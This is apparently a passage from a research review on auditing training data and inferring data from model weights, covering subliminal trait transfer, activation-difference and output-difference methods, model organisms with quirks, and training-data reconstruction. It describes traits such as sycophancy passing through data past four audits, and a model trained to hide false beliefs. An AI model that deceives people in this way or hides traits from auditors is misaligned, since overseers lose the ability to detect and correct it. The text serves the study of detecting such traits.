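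The method was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from an added activation vector instead of a prompt, perhaps because no short text describes that vector well. For the chosen preference data, at least one of three runs gave an informative prompt for almost all of the student models. Other runs produced confused or generic text, so a single run that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

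Gradients may offer another way to examine such data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the data's gradients correlate with the vector the researchers had added to the teacher.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait by training on several datasets from the same teacher. The skills learned differ between datasets, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their method therefore favours directions along which the weight changes have a large average and a small variance across runs. Suppose three training runs move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a coding direction. The average is five times as large for coding, but dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.47 for coding.

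They recovered animal preferences this way without knowing which animals to look for, and could remove them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But the method always returns some direction, so someone has to amplify it and see whether the model's character changes. The method also assumes that the trait is not useful for the tasks, and it can only be used after fine-tuning, so it is no longer an audit of the data alone.

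Madl's results suggest that no single check will catch every trait. Students trained on a sycophantic teacher acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, even though the loss excluded words of agreement and correction, and they passed four audits. A check designed to find a preference about one word had no such preference to detect, because the trait was a way of responding to certain situations.

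### What the data leave undecided

An audit that uses only the data must give the same forecast for every model that might train on it. The number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano produce a preference in one student but not in another, so any such forecast will be wrong for one of them. The same is true of the Llama students with and without the extra tokens, and of the bracket networks that learned different rules from identical strings. A more careful reader or a stronger language model could not correct this error, because the missing information is not in the data.

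The other failures are partly due to current auditing practice. An auditor with a suitable model can add up small effects over a whole dataset, or search a corpus for facts that several documents jointly imply. Emergent misalignment is probably only partly predictable from the data. Someone who has seen earlier cases can treat insecure code as a warning sign, but how far the effect will spread also depends on the model. An auditor with the full training recipe can train the model and test it instead of forecasting its behavior, but still has to think of the right tests.

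None of these experiments measures how often such effects occur by accident in commercial training. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, and the typical demonstration has one teacher with one strong preference. The effect on the student weakened when Hu and colleagues replaced more of the biased numbers with unrelated ones. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes subliminal learning as weaker in smaller open models. The preference data had to be selected deliberately, and most accidental influences in a random sample should cancel out.

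When a company trains a model on the outputs of an earlier version, the two may well share the same starting weights, which makes transfer easiest. If the earlier version has an unwanted habit, the habit could affect everything it writes. The next model would then get the large, consistent supply of examples that researchers had to create on purpose for the experiments.

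## Learning about the data by studying the network

Many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can learn about the data only by studying the network. Even people who have the data can learn about it this way, because the network may have picked up a pattern they never noticed.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from activations

If the model from before fine-tuning is also available, one can compare the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this using text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

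1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. At each position, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the samples.
4. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever a token stands for, and see which words it predicts.
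5. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

Step 4 produced words such as "culinary" for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking. In step 5, the researchers asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about cake.

They tested the method on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some unusual belief or behaviour. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results of steps 4 and 5, and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. This agent identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

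One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from number sequences. The agent identified this preference without prompting the model. In this case the activations revealed the data's effect on the model, which is different from the data's contents.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference:

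h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft,

where P keeps only the part of an activation along that direction. If the direction is (1, 0), the original activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 3), the result is (1, 3). This edit made all three of the models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the lean towards baking had been overfitting.

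The same explanation also weakens the 91% result, because few real datasets are so narrow. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning documents with an equal amount of web text, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The success rate therefore applies to models that researchers build for experiments, and would probably be much lower for a commercial assistant.

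### Comparing outputs

Outputs can reveal more than activations do. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the same web text to the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts the scores for every possible next token. It then identifies the tokens that appear most often among the 100 largest increases. The method still found relevant tokens when ordinary text outnumbered the fine-tuning documents two to one.

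They also tried the method on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs and then trained to hide them. The beliefs were about reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", from the belief that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text limits what the method can find.

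Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the difference to generate text. They start from nothing, or from a single word such as "The", and choose each next token according to

(1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base,

where p_ft and p_base are the probabilities from the fine-tuned and original models. With β = 1, this scores a token by p_ft²/p_base. A common word with probability 0.2 in both models scores 0.2. A drug name whose probability rose from 0.004 to 0.04 scores 0.4, so it becomes the more likely choice even though the fine-tuned model alone would rarely produce it. For 16 of 20 models, the generated text contained at least two specific invented facts, such as exact names or numbers. The activation method usually recovered only the general subject.

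The generated texts also contained something nobody had planned. An expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing, as a baking researcher in one model and the chair of a drug committee in another. Brzozowski and colleagues then searched the training documents, which a version of Claude had written, and found the name there:

| Subject of the false facts | Training documents with the name | Generated texts with the name |
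|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code review | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Claude had apparently defaulted to the same character for unrelated subjects. The networks correctly showed that the character was in the data, but they were unreliable for estimating how often it appeared. Someone with only the baking model would have overestimated the frequency about a hundredfold.

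### The effect of the training method

How easily researchers can find a trait in a network also depends on how the network acquired it. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If ease of detection depended only on behaviour, the quirk should have been about equally easy to find in all of them.

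The results varied widely. One detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly and 16.3% of the time in students that had learned it from such a model's answers. The researchers chose students from a different model family to avoid subliminal learning. Quirks were also usually harder to find when the examples were part of a model's normal preference training than when the researchers added them afterwards. The order of the examples made little difference, though the researchers tested this only for the baking quirk.

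Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing consistently weakened the traces. The results may differ partly because mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves in their experiments, especially in Llama, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant.

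Three quirks in models with about a billion parameters are too few to establish which training methods leave the clearest traces. But some searches failed even though every model had its quirk, so a failed search is weak evidence that a trait is absent.

### Recovering the training examples

In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small image classifiers. They relied on a theorem about certain networks that learn to separate two classes. If training continues for long enough, the weights θ approach a solution of

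θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

apart from their overall scale. Φ(θ; x) is the network's output, ∇Φ is the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. The λᵢ are positive only for some of the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and zero for the rest. Someone who has the weights can therefore start with random images and adjust them, along with the λᵢ, until the two sides match.

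The images found this way may not be the real ones. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a linear network, the equation determines only the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. Two examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the same label and equal λ, therefore give the same sum as two copies of (1, 1). If each hidden unit squares its input, the equation determines only a table of sums of products of coordinates. That table would distinguish these two datasets, but not every pair. With cubes or higher powers, the weights almost always determine the examples with positive λᵢ, if the network is wide enough and the examples meet some further conditions.

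For the more common ReLU units, *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network's weights can fit infinitely many other datasets. For example, replacing an image x with two images, x + v and x − v, gives another such dataset, as long as the same units stay active and the classification doesn't change. If the real images don't vary in every direction, some of these alternatives are arbitrarily far from the real dataset. An attacker needs outside knowledge to choose between them, such as the fact that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. When Refael and colleagues secretly added 5 to every pixel value before training, the attack failed.

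Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, are more optimistic about recovering data from large networks. They argue that full recovery becomes possible when the number of weights is well above the number of examples times the number of values in each. For 100 colour photographs with 3,072 values each, that threshold is 307,200 weights, although 100 are enough to fit the labels. With ten times the threshold, they recovered all 100 photographs. Their result is consistent with that of Refael and colleagues because their theorem also relies on outside knowledge, in this case that every input has a known length. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) makes the same assumption, and its method also requires knowing how much training changed each weight.

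How easily training data can be recovered from a network depends on the form in which training stores the information, as well as on the network's size. *From Latent Space to Training Data* (Alba and López-Rubio, 2026) reconstructs the training points of a tiny network from the input value at which each hidden unit responds most strongly. With 100 points, adding a penalty for units that respond to the same inputs raised the reconstruction error from 0.74 to 1.10, because the penalty pushed these values outside the range of the data. Networks with such a penalty still fitted the data almost as well as those without it.

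Storage capacity also limits how much we can learn about training data from a language model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about half a gigabyte, which is enough for a small fine-tuning set but not for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Broad properties of a dataset are easier to recover than its individual examples. *W2T* (2026) uses only the weights of LoRA fine-tunes to predict attributes of their training data, such as the facial features in a set of portraits. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) recovers the subject area of the training text, though more reliably from activations and generated text than from statistics of the weight changes.

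### Finding a substitute dataset

Haim's method adjusts pixels gradually, which is impossible with words. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore search public text for documents that would have had a similar effect to the original training data. They use the fine-tuned model to label each document, then work out how training on it would change the original model's weights. They then choose a set of documents that together would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

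One test of the method used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. The method chose from Wikipedia passages, which included none of the real training stories. A new model trained on 1,000 chosen passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the original data. On a task with 14 categories, the method reached only 60%, compared with 88% for the original data.

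The chosen passages were useful substitutes for the real dataset but did not closely resemble it. By one measure, their distance from it was 1.07, barely less than the 1.11 for random passages. Underspecification therefore applies in both directions, since the same strings of brackets led to networks with different rules, and here quite different texts led to networks with similar abilities. A dataset that would explain the weights is not necessarily the one that produced them.

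### Useful patterns that people cannot see

A network can also reveal properties of freely available data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make these errors because they respond to real patterns in the images, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a defect of networks.

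In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered each training photograph until a classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels. With ten classes, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for ordinary training.

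In a stricter version, the wrong label was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would label real cats as deer. The new classifier still got 44% of normal photographs right.

A pattern can be both useful and invisible. Suppose that each of 400 pixels is brighter by 0.1 than average in photographs of cats and darker by 0.1 in photographs of dogs, with random variation of about 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. The sum of all 400 averages 40 for cats and −40 for dogs, with random variation of about 20, so its sign identifies the animal correctly about 98% of the time. Lowering every pixel by 0.2 turns a typical cat's sum into a typical dog's, but each change is a fifth of a pixel's random variation.

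The journal *Distill* published several replies the same year. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information had leaked into the random-label version. Features that small alterations can't easily change were enough for about 24% accuracy there, but only about 7% in the stricter version, so the stricter version is better evidence. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs, which suggests that some adversarial examples are just bugs.

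Eric Wallace showed that a new network can learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. When trained only on images that the first network had misclassified, with the wrong labels, the new network still classified many normal images correctly. This suggests that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was partly distillation, in which the alterations carried over what the first classifier had learned. But the test photographs were unaltered, so the patterns carried over must also have been present in those photographs. The conclusion that networks use real patterns people can't see holds despite these objections, although it doesn't cover every adversarial example.

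### From the network to a fact about the data

Ilyas and colleagues could test their claim on normal photographs. Without such a test, a pattern found in a network may have come from the method rather than the data. For example, crosscoders, a kind of SAE trained on two models together to find features that only one of them has, can report features as new when they aren't. Barez and colleagues warn that the sparsity penalty can cause this error. A feature may also look new because fine-tuning rotated its direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which an apparent difference between shared and exclusive features showed up when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true factors, but disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450. A randomised baseline can expose some of these errors, but it can't confirm that a pattern is in the data.

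Studying a network can also reveal only the patterns it has learned, and a network learns mainly what helps with its task. This approach therefore suits questions close to what the network predicts. For instance, learning which sequences recur in nature helps a model fill in missing parts of proteins.

In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou used SAEs to study ESM-2, a protein language model. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern typical of a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, the database they used for comparison. Another database, InterPro, did list the pattern for that protein. ESM-2 had learned from sequences without these labels, so InterPro provided a real check on the finding. Finding a gap in Swiss-Prot's records is a modest result, but it is useful when there are far more proteins than people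 can examine by hand.

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. A simpler classifier based on this finding also worked on a separate group of patients.

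The separate group matters because the time a blood sample waits before processing can also change the fragment lengths. If clinics had handled samples from patients and healthy volunteers differently, the model could have learned to detect the difference in handling instead of the disease. Testing new patients guards against this only if their samples don't have the same difference.
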